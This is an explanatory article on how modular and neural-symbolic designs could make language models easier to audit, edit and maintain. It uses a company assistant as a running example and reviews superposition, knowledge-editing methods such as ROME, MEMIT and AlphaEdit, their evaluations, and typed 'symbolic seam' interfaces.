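# Neural-symbolic and modular language models: what decomposition does for auditing, editing and maintenance

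## What it means for a language model to have parts

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. By repeatedly picking a piece and adding it to the text, it can write an answer, a contract or another program. Modern language models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Grammar, facts, skills and habits of tone are all stored together in these numbers, without labels.

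Neural-symbolic and modular designs are attempts to divide a language model into parts that people can handle separately. A neural-symbolic system combines learned networks with programs that do part of the work by acting on symbols. Symbols are discrete, named items (a fact, a rule, a concept) that a program can manipulate and a person can read. Other designs are neural throughout but let an engineer remove or add pieces. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) calls symbolic tools central to the development of current frontier models, which use search procedures, theorem provers and proof checkers in both training and operation.

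### From text to a prediction

Almost every large language model uses a design called the transformer. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them.

Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions. For each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to mix information from those tokens into the current token's vector. In "The capital of France is", a head can carry information about France to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The rest of the layer, the feed-forward block, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of numbers,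 passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second table. The simplest common choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each of the intermediate results between the two tables is a neuron.

After the last layer, the output layer turns the final vector $h$ into probabilities. It holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary and computes

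$$P(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot h}}$$

where $u_t \cdot h$ measures how well $h$ lines up with that token's vector, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For the sentence about France, "Paris" should take most of the probability.

The weights, or parameters, are the entries of the tables. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes one input. Changing an activation affects a single run, while changing a weight affects every later run that uses it.

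### A company assistant and three change requests

Suppose a company uses a language model as an assistant that answers staff questions, drafts purchase orders and starts workflows. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, describe a very similar assistant and ask what happens when the company adopts a new approval rule. Give the engineers that request and two more:

- A fact has changed. The main warehouse has moved from Antwerp to Ghent.
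- An approval rule has changed. Purchases above €5,000 used to need one manager's approval and now need two.
- A skill must go. The assistant can write scripts that alter payroll records, and the company wants it to lose that ability altogether, which a refusal message would not achieve.

In ordinary software, engineers could meet each request by editing a row in a table, changing a line in a file of rules or deleting a function, but an undivided model has no such separate parts to change. They can add an instruction to the prompt, the text that the model receives before each question, and hope that it outweighs what the model learned in training, or they can retrain the model. Schuler and colleagues point out that retraining for one policy update requires a full round of regression testing, because nobody has reason to assume that the rest of the assistant's behaviour stayed the same.

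### Why the functions are entangled

Entanglement is the storage of several functions in the same weights, so that changing one function affects the others. It results partly from how models are trained. The training procedure shows the model a great deal of text and computes the loss, which is the average of $-\log P$ for the token that actually came next. It then repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing in the loss rewards storing the warehouse's location separately from the grammar of addresses. Schuler and colleagues trace entanglement to this use of one global loss. Because it shapes the early representations, the intermediate steps and the choice of output together, a change to how the network encodes something early on alters the inputs of everything downstream.

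The other cause is a shortage of dimensions. Interpretability researchers call a property that a network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", a feature, and many of them model it as a direction in the space of activations. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activation vector moves in that direction. A space of $m$ dimensions can contain at most $m$ directions at right angles to each other, so a network that represents more than $m$ features must use some directions that overlap. This is called superposition.

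Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in small networks with artificial data in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They gave a network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom present at the same time, so they can share dimensions with little interference.

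In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example of a network that stores two features in a single number. The features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. The network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$, and a decoder reads $f_1$ as present if $h$ is positive and $f_2$ as present if $h$ is negative. The decoder is wrong only when both features are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$. If $p$ is 1%, the total expected squared error is $2p^2$, or 0.0002. Storing one feature perfectly and always treating the other as absent gives an error of $p$, or 0.01, which is fifty times larger.

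Sharing therefore helps prediction but makes the model harder to edit. Let $f_1$ mean "this is about the warehouse" and $f_2$ "this is about payroll". An engineer who wants to switch on the warehouse feature adds 1 to $h$. If the payroll feature was active, $h$ goes from −1 to 0 and the decoder detects neither feature. Ablation, which means switching off a part to see what depends on it, has the same problem, because setting $h$ to zero to remove the payroll feature also removes the warehouse feature. Off-target effects are unwanted changes that an edit causes elsewhere in a model's behaviour.

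Directions can have smaller overlaps in a larger space, but the overlaps add up. Shi and colleagues review a classical bound on the total. For $d$ directions of unit length in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions sum to at least $d(d-m)/m$. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound averages nine units of squared overlap per feature, compared with one unit for the feature's own signal. If most features were active at once, this interference would overwhelm a simple linear readout. Sparsity makes the arrangement workable by keeping most features inactive at any one time.

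Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real language models. The most familiar evidence for superposition is also ambiguous. This is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues show that such neurons can appear without superposition. If two features at right angles are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but rotating them back separates them perfectly. A polysemantic neuron may therefore mean that the features truly overlap, or only that they are being measured along the wrong axes. The difference matters to an engineer because, in the rotated case, the features can be cleanly separated once the right axes are found.

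The components in an engineer's diagram of a transformer make poor parts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that individual neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may spread over several layers. Researchers have not settled on what should replace these components, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the choice of decomposition a core open problem.

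### What software engineers mean by a module

Programmers met a related difficulty half a century ago, when systems already divided into modules were still hard to change. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, used a small indexing program as an example. The program accepts lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. Most programmers of the time would have divided it according to its flowchart, with one module to read the input, one to make the shifts, one to alphabetise them, one to print them, and one to control the others. Each module is small and easy to understand, but they all work directly on the stored text, so a change to how tightly the program packs characters in memory requires a change to every module.

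Parnas's alternative puts the storage format inside a single module. The other modules call it to get, for example, character 3 of word 2 of line 7, and don't depend on how it finds that character, so a change of format requires changing only one module. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module should conceal a design decision that is likely to change, and its interface, the agreed form in which one part passes information to another, should reveal as little as possible. By this standard, a piece of a program is a module only if an engineer can inspect, change or remove it with a limited and predictable effect on the rest.

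Parnas pointed out that the two versions of his indexing program might be identical once assembled into machine code. The advantage of the better division is in the other representations, which people use to understand and change the program. A trained network normally has only its weights, which are comparable to machine code, and no source code that people could reorganise.

Machine learning also weakens the boundaries that engineers do draw. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to formulate the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model combines many input signals and the distribution of one shifts, training may give all the others different weights. Adding or removing a signal, or adjusting a training setting, can have the same effect.

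Their examples also show that dividing a computation into parts does not ensure that the parts can be recombined safely. Models are often combined by voting because their separate errors tend to cancel. If model A errs on questions 1, 2 and 3, model B on question 4 and model C on question 5, the majority is right every time. If A is then improved so that it errs only on question 4, it makes one mistake instead of three, but the majority now gets question 4 wrong because A and B both fail there. Upgrading one part has made the whole system worse, even though its parts are distinct. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem in pipelines, where a model that has learned to compensate for a badly calibrated input can fail suddenly when another team corrects that input.

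Schuler and colleagues distinguish modularity from composability. Modularity divides the execution of a program into pieces, and composability allows people to recombine the pieces safely under explicit contracts. Many current assistants are modular but not composable. Their developers chain prompts, searches and calls to other programs into visible steps, but leave the requirements that connect the steps in the wording of the prompts. Schuler and colleagues propose putting a checked, typed interface, which they call a symbolic seam, at each boundary between steps.

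### Three benefits and how to test them

Parnas expected modules to shorten development, to allow drastic changes to a single module, and to let people study a system one piece at a time. For language models, the corresponding promised benefits are auditing, targeted editing and long-term maintenance. It is easy to claim these benefits for almost any design whose diagram shows separate components, so each claim needs a test that a design could fail.

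Auditing means finding out what produces a model's behaviour and which part is at fault when the behaviour is wrong. The software-quality standard ISO/IEC 25010 has a near equivalent, analysability. According to *Maintainability*, a summary of the standard, analysability covers assessing the impact of an intended change, diagnosing failures and identifying the parts to modify. A fair test is to give an auditor a description of the model's parts and ask for predictions, such as what the assistant will do with a €7,000 order once an engineer disables the part that supposedly holds the approval rule. The engineer then disables that part and compares the result with the prediction. The intervention must be one that nobody used in writing the description. This test measures faithfulness, the degree to which a description matches the computation that produces the output, which can be very low even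 when the description is clear and plausible.

The standard's term for targeted editing is modifiability, the degree to which people can modify a product efficiently without introducing defects or degrading its quality. After the warehouse edit, the assistant should say Ghent however a user phrases the question, and should use the new location in related answers, such as when a driver asks where to collect a pallet. The addresses of the other warehouses should stay the same, and the assistant should still answer Antwerp when asked where the main warehouse was before the move. Removing a skill needs a further check, because a skill that no longer appears in ordinary use may still be recoverable. Testers should try to bring the payroll scripts back with unusual wording and with a little retraining.

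Maintenance repeats the same work over years, and one clean edit is weak evidence that the five-hundredth will also be clean. According to arc42, a software-architecture project, the 2023 edition of the standard defines modularity as a product's capability to limit how much changes to one component affect the others. To find out whether a design has that capability, engineers would need to make a long series of updates and replacements, including replacing the underlying model. Schuler and colleagues suggest recording how local each change stays, how much effort it takes to re-establish confidence in the system, and how often a change breaks an interface contract, but they report no results for these measures.

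A design can provide one benefit of decomposition without another. For example, an engineer might be able to remove the block of weights that holds the payroll skill without damaging the rest of the model, even if an auditor can't understand how the block works.

### What a useful cut has to satisfy

The parts must account for the whole model for the tests to come out well. If the parts an auditor can see reproduce only most of the assistant's answers, the payroll skill may be in what they leave out. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces a method for splitting a trained network's weights into components, and the method's objective includes this condition. The components must be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights; minimal, meaning that any one input needs few of them; and simple, meaning that each is a single basic unit of computation.

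Removing a part must also leave the rest working. Only an intervention can establish this, and much of the evidence about the insides of networks doesn't come from interventions. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can detect this in the activations" up to "this account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to". A classifier that detects "payroll" in the activations with high accuracy supports a claim near the bottom of that scale. It shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, let alone that deleting it would leave the rest working.

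The names of the parts must also match their functions. Of all the conditions, this is the one symbolic designs are most likely to only appear to meet. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Both require the same action, so the system can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still make every training decision correctly. The mistake shows up when somebody reuses the learned concepts in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must not hit a pedestrian. The company assistant could go wrong in the same way if a field labelled "manager approved" actually tracked whether an order came from head office, where managers approve nearly everything. An auditor would find the field correct on past orders and be misled about the next branch-office order.

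### Where to cut

Engineers can leave the network as it is and hand calculation, rules or checks to ordinary programs. They can separate out its memory by keeping facts in a database that the model queries. They can divide the model at the last layer, for example with a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which every prediction must pass. Or they can divide the weights, either during training, by confining a skill to a block that they can later detach, or afterwards, by splitting what the network has already learned.

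Modular systems also differ in what their parts pass to each other. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places these interfaces on a spectrum from the latent vectors inside a network, through graphs and natural language, to logic programs and other formal symbols. Symbolic interfaces are easier to inspect, but people often have to specify their contents by hand.

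Cuts outside the network are the most common in practice. Chiatti and colleagues observe that the economics of product maintenance have pushed mature industrial systems towards modular designs, with little influence from academic neural-symbolic research. Outside cuts suit the approval rule, because a program that blocks a €7,000 order with one approval will block it whatever the network outputs, provided that the order reaches the program. That condition is a real weakness when a language model decides which tool to use and how to interpret the result. Chiatti and colleagues note that reliability then depends on those decisions too, and that they are often brittle. An outside program also cannot remove the payroll skill from the weights; it can only block its use. A cut in the weights could remove the skill, but the parts there are the most entangled and have no labels.

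Dividing a model in any of these ways may reduce its performance. Schuler and colleagues concede that end-to-end training can give better raw results because it exploits dependencies between components that a clean interface would prevent. Parnas faced a milder version of the problem. His better-divided indexing program would spend more time on calls between modules, and he hoped that an assembler could merge the modules before the program ran.

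Neural-symbolic researchers usually classify systems by how the learned and symbolic components fit together. The best-known scheme, by Henry Kautz, has six types. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) restates it but notes that no single taxonomy is universally accepted. Type 1 is a conventional neural network. In Type 2, a symbolic problem solver calls a network as a subroutine, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Type 3 sets a network and a symbolic component side by side. Type 4 trains a network under a regime based on symbolic rules, and Type 5 encodes the rules in the loss function and the weights. Type 6 is full integration, which Kautz said no existing system had reached. Higher numbers mean more integration, which is not obviously better for maintenance. If the company's approval rule were built into the assistant as a Type 4 or Type 5 design, changing the requirement from one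 approval to two would mean retraining. Marra and colleagues point out that auditing is affected too, because people can inspect an explicit symbolic component while the system runs but lose that access when designers build the same knowledge into the training objective.

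## Changing a fact in an undivided model

The company's engineers might not need to divide the model to make the assistant answer Ghent instead of Antwerp. For several years researchers have been developing methods, called knowledge editing or model editing, that calculate a small change to an ordinary model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one subject. These methods are the baseline for modular designs, because separate parts would be hard to justify if a direct edit could reliably replace one fact and leave everything else unchanged.

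### Finding a place to edit

Most of these methods first choose a place in the network and then alter the weights there. The best-known early example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) chose the place by causal tracing. This involves running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the experimenters record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable. In the third, they repeat the noisy run but restore one activation to its value from the first. If much of the lost probability comes back, the answer depends on information at that point.

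The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks contributed far more to this recovery than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties as the model reads the subject's name.

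### Writing the new fact

ROME treats the second table of a feed-forward block, $W$, as a store of keys and values. The neurons' activations at the end of the subject's name form the key $k$, and the block's output $Wk$ is the value. An edit takes three steps:

1. Compute the key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging the neurons' activations over short texts that end with its name.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new answer when it replaces the block's output. A penalty discourages values that change what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
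3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the directions that other keys use. The added term is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

A toy version shows what $C$ does. Suppose that keys and values have two numbers each, and that the numbers in a value measure support for "Antwerp" and for "Ghent". The main warehouse has the key (1, 0). A spare-parts depot, which is staying in Antwerp, has the key (0.6, 0.8). The table

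$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives (1, 0), meaning Antwerp, for both. The warehouse needs the value (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). If the engineer ignores the other key and sets $C$ to the identity matrix, the warehouse moves to Ghent, but the depot's key overlaps with the warehouse's by 0.6 and so receives 60% of the change. Its value becomes (0.4, 0.6), and the model now places the depot in Ghent too. With $C$ computed from both keys, the update is

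$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.75 \\ 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the depot's value stays at exactly (1, 0).

This works because two keys fit into two dimensions. If a third subject has the key (0, 1), no update can move the warehouse without disturbing at least one of the others, and ROME's formula passes 37% of the change to the depot. The same shortage of dimensions causes superposition.

### How researchers score an edit

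Researchers usually report three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, or locality, is the share of prompts about other subjects that the model still answers as it should. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 deliberately false statements. An edit passes if the model assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one, which is a weaker condition than generating the false answer.

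On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, single ROME edits scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% for generalisation and 78.9% for specificity, compared with 83.0% specificity for the unedited model. Fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) matched ROME on efficacy but reduced specificity to 10.3%.

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many at once:

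$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ holds the change that each one needs, and $C_0$ represents the old keys, with a weight that the engineer chooses. The update minimises the total squared error over old and new facts, so it need not store any new fact exactly. MEMIT also spreads the update over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, it scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on the three measures. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, scored about 50% on each, roughly what guessing between two answers would give.

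### Consequences and realistic questions

Those scores, from 2022, omit much of what the company would want. If the warehouse has moved to Ghent, the assistant should also send a driver there to collect a pallet. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called such consequences ripple effects and built RippleEdits, a benchmark with six kinds of test. Some check whether the model can combine the new fact with others it knows, or draw a logical conclusion, such as that a new sibling relation holds in both directions. Others check whether it applies the edit to the subject's other names and leaves unaffected properties alone.

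Even though the test included only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer beforehand, the weight-editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy. They had little trouble with aliases but much more with logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects, which have more connected facts to update. On logical consequences, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. *ChainEdit* (2025), a later attempt to spread edits using logical rules, still calls logical consequences the most challenging category.

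Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found a more basic fault in the scoring. In many evaluations, the tester feeds the model the correct answer word by word. If the target is "Horacio Coppola", the tester supplies "Horacio" before checking the next word, even if the model would have written something else. These evaluations also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues instead let edited models write freely and used another language model to judge the answers. On questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had previously got wrong, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, against about 96% in conventional evaluations. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

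Much of the gap came from what the models wrote after the answer. In one controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B, the judge accepted 95.4% of ROME's answers when the tester truncated them and 47.8% when the model decided where to stop. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. The older scores didn't reflect this failure, though a company would notice it immediately.

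### Tracing does not show where to edit

ROME's early success seemed to support the account of fact storage behind it. Meng and colleagues had found that, on average, edits worked best in about the same layers where tracing effects were strongest. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and tried to overwrite it with ROME at nine layers. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, an edit should work best where that fact's tracing effect is strong.

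At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact, and tracing never added more than about three percentage points.

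They suggest this happens because information builds up across many layers, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact there, and traces of the old fact may survive elsewhere. The experiments used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, so the pattern could differ in larger models.

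An auditor may find an edit more easily than the original fact. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the rank-one pattern that ROME leaves in the weights can help identify the edited layer and the kind of relation that was changed.

### Thousands of edits in succession

The company will need to make more than one edit, and early tests of repeated editing went badly. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that the model's answers about neighbouring subjects steadily deteriorated. Yang and colleagues, using their more realistic scoring, found that after 1,000 successive edits with either ROME or MEMIT, none of three models got more than 0.2% of the edited answers right.

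An influential response, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), removes from each update every component that would act on the keys of facts worth preserving. In the toy example, if only the depot needs protecting, the update can act only along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to the depot's key. Protecting the third subject as well would leave no free direction. Real keys fill the space in a similar way, so AlphaEdit samples 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treats directions in which their keys have almost no component as if they were empty.

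After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its specificity still fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%. Edits along the nearly empty directions disturb preserved facts, and *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that this disturbance grows as edits accumulate, often beyond MEMIT's. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that the projection can also weaken the edit itself when the subject's key lies largely in directions that other keys already use.

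Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original results at 2,000 edits and then tested larger numbers. By 5,000 edits, efficacy had dropped to about 49% on all four models they tested. At 10,000, it had recovered to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3 8B but remained near 48% on the other two, and they could not tell whether the recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and its ability to distinguish requests it should refuse from harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit barely worked on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers are arranged differently inside.

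More recent work has extended the range. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked why MEMIT can handle 10,000 edits in one batch but not one at a time. They proved upper bounds on how large the edited weights can become. The bound grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but only logarithmically if the method protects them, as AlphaEdit does. Their own method keeps a running total of the keys, so each step produces the same weights as a single batch of all the edits so far, and its bound is constant. The equivalence is exact only if edits to one layer do not change the calculations for the next.

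With this method, Qwen3-8B gave the intended answer to 91.3% of edit prompts after 10,000 single edits, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% after the first thousand edits to 70.5%. This is a real advance in preventing collapse, but it is less impressive as editing, because only 49.0% of paraphrased prompts produced the new answer. Locality was 8.8%, down from 11.3% after the first thousand edits. The decline is more informative than the level, because such scores can be low even before editing. Fang and colleagues measured 32% for an unedited Llama 3 8B on a different question set.

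Other methods limit the damage differently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, protect the directions in which the original weight matrices act most strongly, and report sequences of up to 20,000 edits. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, edit through a sparse approximation of the network's computation, and report that models retain their general abilities after 3,000 edits. But harder tests can reveal problems much sooner. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well edited models followed instructions, and its own method's score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

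### Retraining, fine-tuning and prompting

The company has simpler options than a modular model, so poor results for weight editing are not enough to justify one. It could retrain the model on corrected data, which avoids accumulating small patches but is expensive and requires new regression testing. The experiments above compare editing with fine-tuning and prompting, so they don't show how much better full retraining would do.

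Fine-tuning is more competitive than its early scores suggested. In Meng and colleagues' test with 10,000 real-world facts, it reached 69.6% efficacy, compared with 21.0% for ROME and 96.7% for MEMIT. In Yang and colleagues' sequence of 1,000 edits, a fine-tuning method called FT-M averaged 40.5% when the older weight editors had practically stopped working. But FT-M scored between 0.4% and 20.4% on unrelated questions, so it corrected some facts while damaging others.

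For a single fact, prompting is a strong alternative to editing the weights. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in front of each question, introduced by "Imagine that". Averaged over their tests, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX. The remaining errors were also milder. In a sample of LLaMA's failures, the model declined to answer in 71% of cases with the prompt and 45% with ROME, which more often produced a wrong or irrelevant answer. Prompting also leaves the weights intact, and an engineer can withdraw the fact by deleting a sentence.

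A prompt cannot hold every fact the company has ever changed, so a person or a program must choose the relevant ones. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the edits it needs for each question. A company using such a system maintains a separate store of facts and a component that searches it. This design is already modular, though the network itself remains undivided. The success of prompting is therefore a reason to keep changeable facts outside the weights instead of editing the weights by hand.

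The other two change requests are harder for all these methods. ROME and MEMIT attach a new property to a named subject, and Meng and colleagues state that the associations MEMIT edits do not include procedural knowledge. A prompt can state the new approval rule, but it cannot enforce the rule or remove the payroll skill from the weights.

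## Typed interfaces between components, and what happens when one is replaced

A prompt cannot enforce the approval rule, so some researchers would build the assistant from separate components and keep the rule in one place outside the language model. If the connections between components are well designed, engineers should be able to change a rule or replace a component and retest only the parts directly connected to it.

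### Dietterich's modular architecture

In the lecture slides *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, Dietterich (2024) attributes many of the models' faults to their being statistical models of knowledge bases rather than knowledge bases themselves. The example is a table of four executives, three who work in California and one who works in Oregon. Karen Lynch, who works in Rhode Island, is not in the table. If someone asks where she works, a database returns "unknown", while a statistical model of the table gives California a probability of 75% and Oregon 25%.

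Dietterich would limit the language model to understanding and producing language, and give its other work to separate components:

- **World knowledge** moves into a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, with common-sense knowledge stored separately. This should prevent invented facts, keep answers consistent, make updates easy and let users trace an answer to its source.
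- **A situation model** records the goals, plans and beliefs of the user and the system. Together with a memory of past events, it should keep long conversations coherent.
- **Planning and formal reasoning** become components of their own, because language models had done badly at both.
- **Self-monitoring** checks whether outputs are socially and ethically acceptable, and decides when to use the other components.

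At each turn, an encoder updates the situation model with what the user has just written. A decoder then extends the system's plan, retrieves relevant knowledge from the graph and writes the reply.

In this design, moving the warehouse to Ghent means changing one relation in the graph. The approval rule is harder to place, because Dietterich lists general rules and the preconditions of actions among the kinds of knowledge the design still lacks. The design also has no separate place for a skill such as writing payroll scripts. Dietterich suggests training the language model and the knowledge graph together, end to end, but components that learn together can come to depend on each other's peculiarities, which would bring back some of the entanglement the design is meant to remove.

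The slides mark non-linguistic knowledge as unaddressed. The abstract for a version of the talk, Oregon State University's *What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead*, more optimistically states the belief that a modular architecture can address all the shortcomings of language models, but calls the account of how to build one speculation.

In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) proposed combining several neural models with discrete modules for knowledge and reasoning. Their company, AI21 Labs, implemented the design as Jurassic-X.

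### What a symbolic seam contains

A list of components leaves open what may pass between them. Schuler and colleagues concentrate on these connections, and define a symbolic seam, their checkpoint between two components, by four things:

$$\text{Seam}(\phi) = \langle \mathcal{T}_{in},\ \mathcal{T}_{out},\ \mathcal{C}^{(v)},\ \mathcal{S}_{trace} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{T}_{in}$ and $\mathcal{T}_{out}$ are the types of object that may enter and leave, $\mathcal{C}^{(v)}$ is version $v$ of a set of constraints, and $\mathcal{S}_{trace}$ is the format of the record that the seam keeps. In operation, the seam is a function:

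$$\phi: \mathcal{T}_{in} \times \mathcal{C}^{(v)} \rightarrow \mathcal{T}_{out} \times \text{Status} \times \text{Trace}$$

The component takes an object, checks it against the current constraints, and returns an object, a status and a trace. The trace contains the version number and the evidence for the decision.

Suppose an employee writes, "Please order the pallet scanner for €7,000, Marie has signed off." The language model turns this into a record with two fields, an amount of 7,000 and a list of approvers containing Marie's staff number. Version 12 of the constraints requires one approver for orders above €5,000, so the interface returns the status "passed" and the trace "version 12; amount 7,000; approvers required 1, found 1".

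Schuler and colleagues set out four commitments for such a system. Boundary objects must have a declared structure that people can inspect and test. Because a neural component's outputs vary, its type can also include statistical properties, such as a limit on how far its stated confidence may differ from its actual accuracy. Constraints must be in versioned configuration files, so engineers can change or revert them without retraining. The system must write its traces as it makes decisions, so that nobody has to reconstruct an explanation afterwards. A change inside one component must have a limited and diagnosable effect on the others unless the interface changes.

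Engineers can build the first three of these, but the fourth, bounded change propagation, is a prediction about how the resulting system will behave. Schuler and colleagues propose an architecture and a research agenda but report no experiment. Bounded change will remain a goal until engineers can estimate the effect of replacing a component without exhaustive testing, and how to do that is one of the open questions on the agenda. Another is how a contract can describe variable outputs and still be checkable.

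### The approval rule in three designs

With a single model, the engineers face the retraining and full regression testing already described.

A chain of prompts is easier to change than components with typed interfaces, but it is also easier to leave part of the change undone. Suppose one prompt drafts an order, another checks company policy and a third starts the payment, and all three refer to approval by one manager. If the company begins to require more than one approval and an engineer updates only the first two prompts, the assistant may still start a payment after one. Even if the engineer updates all three, the new wording may affect other answers, and there is no interface contract to show which ones to retest.

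With a typed interface, the engineer changes the required number of approvers from one to two and saves the constraints as version 13. The regression test can use stored examples of the objects passed across the interface. An order for €4,900 with no approver should pass, while orders for €7,000 should fail if they have a single approver or list Marie twice. The language model doesn't change, and the engineer can restore version 12 if something goes wrong.

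This works only because the boundary object contains a list of approvers. If its designers had used a single field, "approved: yes or no", the new rule would have required changes to the interface, the component that fills it in and every component that reads it. As with Parnas's modules, the benefit depends on predicting which decisions are likely to change. The seam also doesn't check whether the list is true. If the model records "Marie and Tom have both seen this" as two approvals, the object has the right type and the order goes through. Schuler and colleagues accept that a seam makes the declared interface checkable but does not guarantee all the reasoning that follows.

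### Better parts in worse systems

Changing the approval rule is a relatively easy test, because the rule is ordinary code. Replacing a learned component is harder, since its behaviour is never fully specified.

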